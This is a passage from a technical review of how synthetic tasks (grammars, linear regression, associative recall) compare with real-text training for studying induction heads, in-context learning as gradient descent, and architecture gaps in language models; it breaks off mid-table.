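The grammar model also learned the grammar's structure. By about 4,000 steps, it gave most of its probability to tokens that the rules allowed. Later in training, its internal vectors reflected the parse trees. To test this, the researchers trained a linear probe to make the distance between two words' vectors match the words' distance in the tree. They then reconstructed a tree by linking words that were close together. In layers 5 to 10, about 90% of the links were correct. Accuracy rose only after substantial training, so the architecture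 alone does not explain it.

Function vectors and induction heads appeared at about the same time, and work on large language models suggests they may be linked. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes heads that continue patterns of abstract variables instead of particular tokens. The output of these heads can act as a function vector.

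The comparison with OLMo-1B supports only part of the claim. The researchers didn't test function vectors in that model, to save computing time, so the study has no real-text result for them. They measured the Hydra effect only between neighbouring layers, although the layer-level result was the weak one in the toy experiment.

A positive Hydra score may not indicate a backup mechanism. McGrath and colleagues found that late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the most likely token. If an ablation weakens that token, these layers may lower its logit less. The Hydra score would count this as compensation, although no other part of the model has taken over the ablated part's work.

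OLMo-1B is also about 60 times larger than the synthetic models. Rohweder and colleagues describe the rise in its induction score as comparable to the grammar model's, but the timing is hard to interpret. After 6,000 steps, the grammar model had read about 3 billion tokens (1,024 sequences of 512 tokens per step), while OLMo-1B, at about 4 million tokens per step, would have read about 24 billion. Aoyama and colleagues excluded OLMo from their study of timing because its first public checkpoint, after 1,000 steps, probably comes after induction heads have formed.

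Their emergence law for real text predicts that induction heads form after roughly 900 updates at the grammar model's batch size and context length, far earlier than 6,000. The law comes from larger models with a larger vocabulary, so it may not apply here. Still, the gap is a reason to treat the grammar as evidence about whether these heads form, not when.

### Differences between the two generators

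Rohweder and colleagues intended the n-gram data and the grammar data to have similar surface statistics. According to the published rules, however, they differ a great deal. If h is the recent history and t is the number of a token, counting from 0, the n-gram generator uses

P(t | h) ∝ 1 / (t + 1)^α_h

Only the exponent α_h depends on the history, so token 0 is the most likely next token after every history. Half of the histories have an exponent of 2 or more, which gives token 0 a probability of at least 61%. At the lowest allowed exponent, 1.2, its probability is still 23%.

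The grammar's most common words change from one document to the next. Over millions of documents, each subject occupies every rank, so all subjects are about equally frequent in the corpus. In the n-gram corpus, the same few tokens dominate throughout. The grammar's settings also list ten repetitions of each document, which the n-gram data doesn't have.

The n-gram model may have failed to form induction heads because its data had no nested structure or no document-level ranking, or because the fixed probabilities left almost nothing to learn from context. Two more training runs would help separate these explanations. One would reshuffle the n-gram generator's tokens for each document without adding a grammar. The other would keep the grammar but use the same ranking in every document.

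### Induction heads without a grammar

Earlier experiments come close to the first of those runs. Transformers formed induction heads on the trigger-token data described in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, Aoyama and colleagues' semi-natural data, and Edelman and colleagues' Markov chains, which change with every sequence. None of these datasets has nested structure.

| | No nested grammar | Nested grammar |
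|---|---|---|
| No random choice shared across the document | No induction heads (Rohweder and colleagues' n-gram data) | Not tested for induction heads |
| A random choice shared across the document | Induction heads (Edelman and colleagues) | Induction heads (Rohweder and colleagues' grammar) |

If hierarchy means nested levels of structure, the result in the lower left cell refutes the claim that induction heads require it. If it means only that each document has a hidden choice that affects all its parts, the results agree. In Edelman and colleagues' data, the hidden choice is the set of transition probabilities. In Aoyama and colleagues' data, the choice is visible in the first half of the sequence, but it also makes earlier text useful for predicting later tokens.

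Repetition alone does not make induction heads useful. In the n-gram data with an exponent of 2, when a token repeats, the token after it matches the one that followed it before about 40% of the time, well above the reliability at which induction heads formed in Aoyama and colleagues' data. But a fixed table already predicts these matches, because token 0 is always likely, so a model gains nothing by looking back. Aoyama and colleagues added repeats that their table of word pairs could not predict.

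The grammar shows the reverse. Two verbs in the same document match only about 4% of the time, but copying an earlier verb is still more than ten times as likely to be right as a guess that ignores the document, which is right only 0.3% of the time. The important factor seems to be how much the earlier text improves on the fixed probabilities.

A model can also use a shared choice without induction heads. In the earlier example with two topics and two symbols, an ideal model only has to count the symbols so far, whatever their order. Induction heads become useful when the choice affects which token follows which. The grammar meets this condition only loosely, because its document ranking determines which verbs are common but lets any of them follow any subject. A model would do best to count all the earlier verbs, not just those that followed the same subject. The document ranking therefore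 does not fully explain why exact matching rose so sharply. The repeated documents may have contributed, if they reproduced whole passages.

Hierarchy may still affect what an induction head computes. In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) drew new rules for each sequence for how the next token depends on the last k tokens. The rules for different contexts were independent in one version, while in the other, contexts with the same ending had similar rules, so evidence from a short, common context could help predict what follows a longer, rarer one. The second version has a hierarchy of context lengths but no grammar or document structure.

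Transformers formed induction circuits in both versions. The researchers showed that such a circuit can give each earlier position a weight of

exp(Σ_{r in M} β_r)

where M is the set of places at which the earlier context matches the current one, and β_r is a learned strength for place r. Suppose k is 2 and both strengths are 2. A full match then has a weight of about 55, a match at one place about 7, and no match 1. The prediction blends exact matches with partial ones. When the rules were independent and each sequence began with a special start token, the models mainly relied on exact matches, with a small constant added to every count. When the rules were related, they also used partial matches.

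Language models trained on real text appear to contain both simple and more selective induction heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) used sequences in which the same token can have two successors, depending on what came before it. Some heads in earlier layers attended about equally to both successors, while others in later layers learned from the prompt to attend to the correct one. These later heads did the same in natural language.

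### How models learn nested rules

The upper right cell of the table describes an ordinary grammar with fixed probabilities. In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2025) trained small transformers on such grammars and studied the models' errors, but did not look for particular attention heads. They divided each grammar into subgrammars, such as the rules that generate one type of phrase, and proved that a model's excess loss (its loss above the lowest possible value) is the sum of its excess losses on the subgrammars.

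Recursion can multiply a small error. Suppose a grammar rewrites S as "x" with probability p and as "(S and S)" otherwise. Generating a string then takes 1/(2p − 1) rewrites of S on average. If the model's average error per rewrite is C, the average total error is C/(2p − 1). This is 2C at p = 0.75 and 10C at p = 0.55, compared with C without recursion.

The transformers improved on all subgrammars in parallel, instead of mastering the simple ones first. The sum does not guarantee this, but Schulz and colleagues proved that it happens if learning one subgrammar never makes the model worse at another. They did not test whether their models met this condition, which resembles Rohweder and colleagues' assumption about gradients.

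A low loss also did not mean the models had fully learned the rules. One model trained on nested parentheses still predicted well when the researchers lengthened the input without nesting it more deeply. Its errors grew as the nesting deepened, even though the correct next-token probabilities were the same in both tests. Deep nesting is rare in the training data, so these errors hardly affect the average loss. The parse-tree score of Rohweder and colleagues' model is also an average, so it may hide failures on deeply nested sentences.

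Other researchers have found that models learn grammars in stages. Schulz and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Cagnetta and Wyart in which the grammars had no recursion and the models predicted only the last token. In *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*, Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026) used grammars with two levels of rules and found that the order of the stages also depends on how many likely expansions each symbol has.

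In dense grammars, where each symbol has many likely expansions, models first learned to predict a token from its immediate neighbour in the tree, after a number of steps proportional to the number of symbols, V. Learning to use the full context took a number of steps proportional to V³. In sparse grammars, models learned everything at once, after a number of steps proportional to √V. Doubling V therefore makes full learning take eight times as long in a dense grammar but only about 1.4 times as long in a sparse one. Before using a grammar to predict the order in which models learn real syntax, a researcher would need to estimate how sparse the rules of real language are.

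## In-context learning as gradient descent

One of the best-known theories of in-context learning comes from linear regression, a proxy that, unlike grammars and Markov chains, has no symbols. According to this theory, a transformer runs gradient descent on the examples in its context. Gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks, repeatedly moves a model's parameters in the direction that reduces the error fastest. A transformer's own parameters stay fixed while it reads, so the parameters it adjusts would have to belong to a much smaller model that exists only in its activations.

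### The regression task

*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) set out the version of the task that most later work uses. For each sequence, the generator draws a new weight vector w and several random inputs x_i, and computes y_i = w · x_i. The transformer reads the pairs (x_1, y_1), …, (x_n, y_n) and must predict y for one more x.

In the original experiment, each input had 20 numbers, so 20 examples were enough for least squares, the standard statistical method, to determine w exactly and make no error. The transformer's normalized squared error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. The transformer had clearly learned a good method, but these errors aren't enough to identify it.

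### One gradient step in one attention layer

Suppose x is a single number, the hidden weight is 2, and the examples are (1, 2), (2, 4) and (−1, −2). The squared error of a guess w, and its gradient, are

L(w) = ½ Σ (w x_i − y_i)²,  L′(w) = Σ (w x_i − y_i) x_i

At w = 0 the gradient is −(2 + 8 + 2) = −12. One step with a learning rate η of 0.1 moves w from 0 to 1.2. For a new input of 3, the prediction is 3.6, and the correct answer is 6.

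An attention layer can produce the same 3.6 without writing down w. It multiplies the new input by each earlier input, which gives attention weights of 3, 6 and −3. It then multiplies each weight by η y_i, which is 0.2, 0.4 and −0.2, and adds the results: 0.6 + 2.4 + 0.6 = 3.6. In general,

Σ (x_i · x)(η y_i) = (η Σ y_i x_i) · x

The left side is what the attention layer computes, and the right side is the prediction after one gradient step from zero. The match requires linear attention, which omits the softmax that keeps ordinary attention weights positive and makes them sum to 1. It also requires each token to contain both x_i and y_i.

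Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, tested whether training finds this solution. They trained a single linear attention layer, mostly on sequences of ten examples with ten-dimensional inputs, and compared it with a layer whose weights they set by hand to perform one gradient step. The two layers made almost the same predictions on 10,000 new tasks and failed in the same way on inputs outside the training range. After a simple rescaling, the researchers could also average the trained weights with the hand-set ones without raising the loss. The evidence is strong because it compares the layers' weights as well as their predictions.

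Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023) proved in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* that if the inputs and hidden weights come from a standard normal distribution, one gradient step gives the lowest expected loss that a single linear attention layer can reach. The best possible predictor would need to invert a matrix built from the examples, which such a layer can't do.

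If some input directions vary more than others, the best layer still takes one gradient step but first multiplies the gradient by a fixed matrix. If the y values come from a random neural network instead of a linear function, the best layer still takes a gradient step for linear regression, because it can't exploit anything more complex. Much of the result is therefore due to the layer's limits, which is a reason to doubt that it extends to deeper models.

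### Deeper transformers

Von Oswald and colleagues found that linear transformers with several layers did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. These models matched GD++ well, a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step to correct for the curvature of the loss. The match was looser for transformers with ordinary softmax attention.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that full transformers use something closer to Newton's method. Gradient descent is a first-order method, which means it uses only the slope of the loss. Second-order methods also use the curvature. The version in their comparison, Iterative Newton, improves an estimate M of the inverse of S = XᵀX, where the rows of X are the inputs:

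M_{k+1} = 2M_k − M_k S M_k

It then predicts with the weights M Xᵀy. In the one-dimensional example, S is 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 and Xᵀy is 12. If both methods start from the guess of 1.2, they improve as follows.

| Further steps | Gradient descent | Iterative Newton |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| 2 | 1.872 | 1.949 |
| 3 | 1.949 | 1.9987 |

Gradient descent multiplies the relative error by 0.4 each time, while Newton's method squares it.

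Fu and colleagues trained 12-layer GPT-2-style models and read out a prediction after every layer. From about layer 3 to layer 9, each layer advanced the prediction by roughly three Newton steps. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match the layers grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers advanced the prediction as much as hundreds of gradient steps. In a harder version of the task, half of the input directions had 100 times the variance of the others. Gradient descent then needed about 2,000 steps, but the transformer still matched 21 Newton steps.

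This evidence comes from comparing predictions, not weights, and Fu and colleagues claim only that the models approximate some second-order method. They proved that a transformer can run Newton's method at one step per layer, but the trained models advanced three times as fast, so they were not using exactly that construction. The dispute is also partly about what counts as gradient descent. GD++ already corrects for curvature, and Fu and colleagues note later work showing that a variant of gradient descent can match Newton's speed.

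A more basic objection is that the models may not be running any regression algorithm. Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024), in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, trained more than 30 small transformers on functions of the form f(x) = ax + b, drawing a, b and x from a standard normal distribution. They then tested the models on larger coefficients by raising the standard deviation of a and b. The table gives the mean squared error at each standard deviation.

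| Method | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer transformer | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 64.6 |
| Average of the three nearest examples | 0.03 | 0.27 | 1.09 | 4.01 |
| Always predicting zero | 2.19 | 19.22 | 52.23 | 199.31 |

Least squares would make no error here because the data contain no noise. The transformers' predictions stayed within limits that were often close to the largest and smallest values in training.

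A model that runs gradient descent can still fail outside its training range, because a learning rate tuned for small inputs can be too high for large ones. That doesn't explain the failure here, since this test increased only the coefficients and not the inputs. The predictions of gradient descent from zero, Newton's method and least squares are all proportional to the y values, so raising the coefficients from 3 to 10 should raise the squared error about 11-fold, but it rose more than 200-fold. The models approximate regression well on familiar values but don't follow a rule that holds for all values.

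Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, found the same weakness on problems with five unknowns and 20 equations. Making the target values ten times larger multiplied a 12-layer transformer's error by about 100 million. They trace part of the problem to softmax. Gradient descent depends on multiplying numbers, and they proved that a single softmax attention layer can't multiply two numbers exactly for all inputs.

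### Tests on models trained on text

The theory became influential because von Oswald and colleagues suggested that in-context learning in language models works in a similar way. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, separate two claims. One is that some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent. The other is that pretraining on natural text produces such weights. The regression work supports the first, and Shen and colleagues dispute three steps from there to the second:

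- The regression models trained directly on the kind of task that later tested them. Language models learn to predict text and acquire in-context learning along the way.
- The hand-set weights are mostly zeros. At the size of LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, more than 99.99% of the entries in the query and key matrices would have to be zero, and the real matrices are far less sparse.
- Gradient descent on a whole batch of examples gives the same result in any order, but language models are sensitive to the order of examples in a prompt.

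The first objection is the strongest. The second counts for less because the construction isn't unique. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that only certain products of the matrices have to match, and a change of coordinates could spread the same computation over matrices with few zeros. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, 2023) reply to the third objection that gradient descent also depends on order if it takes the examples one at a time. But Shen and colleagues compared LLaMA with two such variants and found that in-context learning was still much more sensitive to order.

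Their main experiment gave LLaMA-7B one to eight examples from four text classification datasets, either in the prompt or as training data for up to 200 passes of fine-tuning. They fine-tuned either the whole model or only the value matrix of one middle or deep layer. They compared accuracy, the ten most likely next tokens, and the probabilities of the tokens that appeared in both lists. Prompting and fine-tuning differed clearly on all three measures. Reordering the examples in a prompt changed the outputs much less than replacing the prompt with fine-tuning did.

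This is good evidence that prompting is not equivalent to ordinary fine-tuning, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret. On one dataset, models fine-tuned with different learning rates and durations also had little in common with each other, so a prompted model's low similarity to any one of them is not very informative. Shen and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not search every subset of parameters for a hidden smaller model.

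Deutch and colleagues re-examined a 2023 study by Dai and colleagues, which was the main evidence for the theory in real language models. Dai and colleagues had measured how examples in the prompt changed the output of each attention layer in GPT-like models, and found that fine-tuning produced similar changes.

Part of the similarity came from how Dai and colleagues measured it. They scaled each output vector to length 1 before subtracting the original output, so the original didn't cancel out completely. Deutch and colleagues showed that with this measure, two unrelated random changes can score 0.25 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Without the scaling, the average score in a 1.3-billion-parameter model fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

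They then ran the test on models with random weights, which can't learn from examples in a prompt. Across five datasets, the corrected score averaged 0.09 for both trained and untrained models, so the remaining similarity didn't require learning. A second measure, based on changes in attention before the softmax, was less damaging to the theory. The trained model averaged 0.22 and the untrained one 0.15, but most of that difference came from a single dataset.

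Results are similar in newer models. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025), in *IA2*, compared prompting with fine-tuning in Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. Given the same examples, the two methods produced different activations, most of all in the middle layers. Mishra and Khashabi also worked on the LLaMA study, so this isn't a fully independent replication. The researchers also tested an extra training step. Before fine-tuning a Qwen3 model on four examples of sentiment classification, they trained it to reproduce the activations it had when the examples were in its prompt. Accuracy reached 90%, compared with 65% for ordinary fine-tuning and 85% for prompting alone. The activations apparently contained information about the task that the model didn't learn through gradient descent on the labels.

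### A weaker correspondence

Deutch and colleagues point out that "gradient descent" means different things in the two lines of work. In the regression studies, the transformer updates a small implicit function, usually linear. Dai and colleagues compared prompting with updates to the entire language model. Evidence against this stronger correspondence leaves the one in the regression studies largely untested.

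The strong version also has a structural problem, because a layer's update in ordinary training depends on the layers after it, while a layer in a forward pass can use only what earlier layers have computed. Deutch and colleagues tried a version of gradient descent in which each layer makes its own prediction and learns only from the error in that prediction. This version resembled in-context learning more closely, raising the average similarity score for attention outputs from 0.10 to 0.17. The scores are still low, and the researchers couldn't rule out that they rose only because the method changes the layers more strongly.

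Some recent results seem to support the theory more than they do. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that the effect of a prompt on a transformer block is identical to a small change in the weights of its MLP. Let a be the attention layer's output without the examples, δ the change the examples cause, and W the first matrix of the MLP. In the simplest case, the weight change is

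ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Then (W + ΔW)a = W(a + δ), so the altered MLP produces the same output without the examples as the original MLP does with them. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) extended the result to current architectures in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*. They reproduced the outputs of Gemma 3 models almost exactly, recomputing the weights for every token.

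Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that any sequence of weight changes, including the implicit ones here, can be rewritten as gradient steps. The identity also holds for random weights and for prompts that contain no examples, so it has the same problem as the earlier similarity scores. Dherin and colleagues also report that the implicit changes point in much the same direction as real fine-tuning updates, but only in transformers trained on regression.

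Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, make a more modest claim about prompts in which each example comes with a score. They prove that attention can combine such examples much as policy gradient, a reinforcement learning method, would, though the match is exact only under simplifying conditions. In several language models, attention was stronger for higher-scoring examples, and the outputs shifted towards them. A model that copies from the best examples might produce both results.

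### What regression leaves out

The regression proxy differs from pretraining on text in several ways, and the evidence that each difference matters varies in strength. It is clearest for architecture. Liu and colleagues and Naim and colleagues kept the regression data but used standard transformers with softmax attention, and the exact gradient step that a linear layer learns no longer appeared. Language models also use softmax attention, so there was little reason to expect the exact step in them, whatever their training data.

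The training data are another possible explanation. Real text contains more than input-output pairs from one family of functions, and it gives a model knowledge of tasks before it sees a prompt. In regression, each prompt uses new weights that the model has to infer. A language model that reads three English words with their French translations only has to recognize a task it already knows, and function-vector heads could then carry that task to the next word. One of Shen and colleagues' results fits this account. When they fine-tuned LLaMA to sort news articles by topic, eight examples gave 42% accuracy, and it took 512 to reach 69%, roughly what prompting achieved with far fewer. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) proposes that language models have several in-context mechanisms and that the structure of the prompt determines which one they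 use. If so, gradient descent could be one of these mechanisms without explaining the others.

However, none of these studies trained the same transformer on both regression and text, so the role of the training data remains an inference. The role of discrete tokens is even more speculative. Regression uses continuous numbers and text uses discrete words, but transformers represent words as continuous embedding vectors, and *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) argues that transformers may learn even classification, where the answers are discrete, by a form of gradient descent. Putting x and y in separate tokens doesn't rule out gradient descent either. When von Oswald and colleagues did this, a two-layer model learned to copy each pair into one token and then take a gradient step, although training took about ten times as long. A direct test would train one architecture on text mixed with a shrinking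 share of regression sequences and check at each share which algorithm the model uses on new regression prompts.

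## Associative recall and the gap it missed

The regression studies don't show which missing property of text matters. Researchers studying associative recall answered that kind of question by measuring real text and then changing the generator to match. The finding they were testing was a ranking of architectures, specifically whether designs that use less compute could do as well as attention.

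### The original test

Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. Gated convolutions are cheaper. A convolution computes its output at position i as

y_i = Σ_j k_j ⊙ u_{i−j}

where u_{i−j} is the vector j positions back, k_j is a vector of learned weights for that distance, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The weights k_j are the same for every text. Gating then multiplies the result by a second vector that does depend on the text. H3, Hyena and RWKV are well-known architectures that fit this description.

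Their designers used associative recall, in which a model returns the value paired with a key, as a cheap test. For example, after

D 7 K 2 M 9 R 4 K

the correct answer is 2. There was one query per sequence, always at the same position, and fewer than 50 symbols. Gated convolutions solved the task perfectly at most sequence lengths. Since induction heads perform the same kind of look-up, this seemed a good sign that the new models would match attention on text.

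### Where the models differed on real text

Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, trained 17 language models on the Pile, covering five architectures and sizes from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They compared the models by perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss), where lower is better. Attention had the lowest perplexity at every size. The best gated convolution's perplexity was higher by 2.1 points at 70 million parameters, 0.6 at about 160 million and 0.35 at about 360 million.

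To find out which tokens caused the gap, the researchers looked for token pairs repeated within a passage. If a passage mentioned "Tim Rice" twice, for example, they counted the second "Rice" as a recall token unless the pair had occurred more than 1,250 times in the 10 billion training tokens. This limit excluded pairs such as "of the", which a model can memorize. Recall tokens made up 6.4% of the text.

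Let p be that proportion, r the average loss on recall tokens and ℓ the average loss on all tokens. The share of the gap due to recall is

share = p × (r_model − r_attention) / (ℓ_model − ℓ_attention)

with a maximum of 100%, which applies when a model beats attention on the other tokens. For the smallest Hyena model, the loss was 1.32 higher than attention's on recall tokens and 0.153 higher overall. The formula gives 0.064 × 1.32 / 0.153, or about 55%. The published figure is 61%, which would fit a value of p closer to 7%. Across H3, Hyena and RWKV at the three smaller sizes, the published shares range from 58% to 100% and average 82%.

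That average leaves out the 1.4-billion-parameter models, for which Arora and colleagues report a share of 40%. The share calculated from those models' perplexities is even lower, about a quarter. Recall was therefore a smaller part of the problem at the largest size, but it was still a problem. On recall tokens, the 1.4-billion-parameter Hyena model had a perplexity of 3.43, while an attention model one twentieth of its size, trained on a fifth as much text, reached 2.41.

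### The repaired task

Recall in real text differed from recall in the old test in several ways. One passage often required several look-ups, at different positions and over different distances. Most recall tokens came within 100 tokens of the earlier pair, but the distances followed a power law, so some were much longer. In an article about a video game, a Hyena model completed the name "SubSpace" after a short gap but failed after a gap of more than 1,000 tokens, where attention succeeded. Language models also have vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 tokens, far more than the number of entries in their internal vectors (the model's width). In the old test, the vocabulary was smaller than the width, so each symbol could have its own dimension.

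Arora and colleagues put these properties into a new task, multi-query associative recall. The generator uses half of a large vocabulary as keys and half as values, and pairs them at random for each sequence. It places the chosen pairs at the start, then repeats each key later at a distance drawn from a power law. The earlier example might become

D 7 K 2 M 9 R 4 M _ D _ R _ K _

where the model has to fill the blanks with 9, 7, 4 and 2. The matching keys are 4, 10, 6 and 12 positions apart, so a single sequence now requires look-ups over four different distances. The old version required only one.

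The researchers trained two-layer models on this task with 8,192 symbols and sequences of 64 to 512 tokens. Attention models with a width of 64 solved it at every length. Gated convolutions exceeded 90% accuracy only if their width was at least the sequence length.

The cause is the fixed weights k_j. To answer the final K in the example, a model has to match it with a token 12 positions back and retrieve the token that follows it. That distance varies between sequences, but a convolution applies the same weights to every sequence. It therefore has to keep information from every distance that might matter, and longer sequences have more such distances. Attention computes its weights from the tokens, so it can find a match at any distance.

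Arora and colleagues tested this explanation with BaseConv, a simplified gated convolution. When they gave it a filter computed from each sequence, with spikes at the distances between matching keys, the width it needed hardly grew with sequence length. They also proved that fixed filters can solve the task with less width, but their construction needs more layers as sequences get longer. The width requirement therefore applies to shallow trained models, not to all gated convolutions.

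Two existing models with 7 billion parameters also differed on the task. RWKV became worse at recalling the values as the number of pairs in a sequence rose from 16 to 256, while Llama 2, which uses attention, did not.

### Back to real text

A task could separate architectures for a reason unrelated to language, so the researchers returned to the Pile and added attention to three layers of BaseConv, but only for selected tokens. If recall was the main weakness, attention for tokens that had already occurred in the passage should be enough. The table gives perplexities for models with 125 to 168 million parameters.

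| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention throughout | 11.01 | 2.16 | 12.45 |
| BaseConv | 12.90 | 8.68 | 13.29 |
| BaseConv, attention for random tokens | 12.13 | 5.33 | 12.83 |
| BaseConv, attention for repeated tokens | 11.06 | 2.70 | 12.19 |
| BaseConv, attention for tokens the model selects | 11.06 | 3.20 | 12.14 |

Adding attention for repeated tokens took the model from 12.90 to 11.06, which closed 97.4% of the overall gap to the target of 11.01. Selecting tokens at random closed only 41%, and at about 360 million parameters it made the model worse than plain BaseConv. Extra attention alone therefore doesn't explain the result.

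The 97.4% figure slightly overstates the role of recall. The hybrids' recall was still somewhat worse than the attention model's, but they had about 30% more parameters and made up the difference by doing better on the other tokens.

### Starting from the errors

The same procedure could repair other generators. Researchers train two kinds of model on the same real text and compare their losses token by token. They find the tokens that account for most of the difference and measure the conditions under which those tokens occur, such as their frequency, their distance from the relevant context, and the size of the vocabulary. They then build those conditions into the generator. The models should rank in the same order on the new task as on real text, and a change that fixes the problem on the task should also help on real text.

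The original test covered a relevant skill but was too easy because it left out the conditions that make recall difficult in real text. A perfect score did not reveal this problem. The drawback of starting from real errors is that the models have to be pretrained first.

The result also depends on the rule for sorting tokens, because the generator will lack whatever the rule misses. Arora and colleagues counted only exact repetitions. In one of their examples, a passage explains that an iPhone was over budget and that the writer bought an Android phone instead. When the passage later continues "It was much", a model might predict "cheaper". This requires recalling the earlier sentence, but no pair of tokens repeats, so both their measurements and the task leave out this kind of recall.

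### Tuning and saturation

Some later results for recurrent models, which read a text while updating a memory of fixed size, depended on the training settings. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (Okpekpe and Orvieto, 2025) repeated the multi-query task with more closely spaced learning rates. Earlier experiments had tried only four learning rates, which could miss the narrow range where Mamba, a popular recurrent architecture, works. With better tuning, Mamba solved the task at widths far below the sequence length.

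This is consistent with the explanation based on fixed weights, because Mamba's updates depend on the input. Hyena's filters are fixed, and its single-layer version still needed a width greater than the sequence length. But a poor learning rate can cause a failure on a synthetic task that is easily mistaken for a limit of the architecture. In *Voltic* (2026), even a transformer reached a near-perfect score on the standard task only with a lower learning rate than the other models used.

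The standard task may also have become too easy for current designs. In *Voltic*, seven models scored above 99.8% on a version that showed each pair three times, so their scores were too close together to rank them. Researchers have since made the task harder. *DART* (2026) uses a version that fills the gaps between queries with random tokens instead of blanks, which makes the sequence denser and more like text. *Optimal Decay Spectra for Linear Recurrences* (2026) trains models on sequences of 512 tokens and tests them on up to 4,096, with proportionally more pairs to remember.

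### Keys that are longer, ambiguous or far from their values

Other variants make the relation between key and value more complex. In *Tasklets*, Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) tested 24 architectures on the multi-query task, a version with distracting tokens, and one called fuzzy recall, in which keys and values can span several tokens. Fuzzy recall still requires exact matches, so it doesn't cover synonyms or paraphrases. Softmax attention had a clear advantage on recall, with some recurrent models close behind. *Overcoming Long-Context Limitations of State-Space Models via Context-Dependent Sparse Attention* (2025) points out another simplification, that each key has only one value. In its alternative, joint recall, the value depends on both the key and a stated context, much as the meaning of a word depends on the sentence around it.

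The position of the value can affect the mechanism a model uses as well as its score. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, a different group, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), trained small models on single-query recall with a large vocabulary. They corrupted the relevant key, then restored the model's original internal vector at one position to see where the lost information had been. In attention models, restoring the vector at the value recovered the answer, as expected of an induction head. In Mamba, the answer usually came back when they restored the vector at the query, because the first layer had already completed the look-up. Mamba relied on a short convolution over neighbouring tokens and failed to learn the task without it.

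The researchers then used a grammar to generate sequences in which a key and its value could be several tokens apart. Mamba now matched or beat every other architecture. It also learned the task without the short convolution, using a two-layer induction mechanism like the one in attention models. Someone who studied Mamba only on adjacent pairs would conclude that it cannot do recall without the short convolution. But the grammar had only 20 symbols, so the vocabulary size changed along with the distance between key and value.

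### Recall in newer language models

*Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, 2026) repeated the analysis of recall tokens on a softmax attention model and four newer models that use forms of linear attention, which compresses earlier text into a fixed-size memory. Each model has about 340 million parameters. On FineWeb-Edu, only 1.7% of tokens met the definition of a recall token. The proportion depends on the corpus and the tokenizer. With GPT-2's tokenizer, it was 2.4% on FineWeb-Edu and 4.3% on a subset of the Pile.

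On recall tokens, the newer models' loss was still 0.12 to 0.22 higher than softmax attention's, compared with a difference of −0.02 to 0.04 on other tokens. But recall no longer explains most of the overall gap. Applying the formula from *Zoology* to the rounded losses gives recall a share of roughly 7% to 20% of the gap for three of the models, and the fourth had a lower overall loss than softmax attention. The 82% figure therefore applies to the architectures and text of the original study, not to models without attention in general.

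The new measurements also cover rare words that reappeared at least 512 tokens after their first mention. When the same token preceded the word both times, the linear models' loss was 0.52 to 0.85 higher than softmax attention's. When the preceding token was different, their loss was only 0.02 to 0.20 higher. The multi-query task therefore tests the kind of recall on which the architectures differ most, but it provides little evidence about recall from a looser cue, which is hard for all of them.

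A model may have enough memory for recall and still not use it. In *Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size*, Parnichkun, Tumma and colleagues (2025) estimated how much of its memory a model uses and found that this correlated with accuracy on the multi-query task. Lindqvist and Orvieto found that a single layer of DeltaNet, one of the linear models, learned to retrieve 3,442 of 4,096 pairs when trained directly on the task. Yet after ordinary training on text, a full DeltaNet model predicted only 56% of the tokens correctly when repeating a passage of 2,048 tokens, compared with 95% for softmax attention. After training on copying, the DeltaNet model reached 99.8% on passages twice as long.

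The repaired task can therefore show what an architecture can learn, but not whether it will learn it from ordinary text. To test whether text provides too little practice, the researchers repeated sentences within the training passages and gave more weight to tokens that benefited from distant context. Applying both changes during the last 20% of training closed the gap between the linear models and a normally trained softmax model on long-distance recall tokens. This required no change in memory size, though general language modelling became slightly worse. Linear models are still weak at retrieval at 8 billion parameters, and the next case tests an architectural remedy at that scale.

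## Canon layers, from small synthetic tasks to 8 billion parameters

The Canon layer is a small component that mixes each token's vector with the vectors of the three tokens before it. In Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu developed it on artificial tasks, using models small enough to train in less than a day. A first experiment on real text showed few of the predicted benefits. In Part 4.2, Allen-Zhu repeated the test with larger models and at least ten times as much text, and most of the benefits appeared. A finding can therefore seem not to transfer when the real-text test just used too small a model or too little text.

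### The synthetic playground

The playground's five tasks need several layers of computation, and the models have to answer without writing down intermediate steps. Allen-Zhu left out associative recall because small, shallow models solve it too easily.

| Task | What the model has to do | Skill |
|---|---|---|
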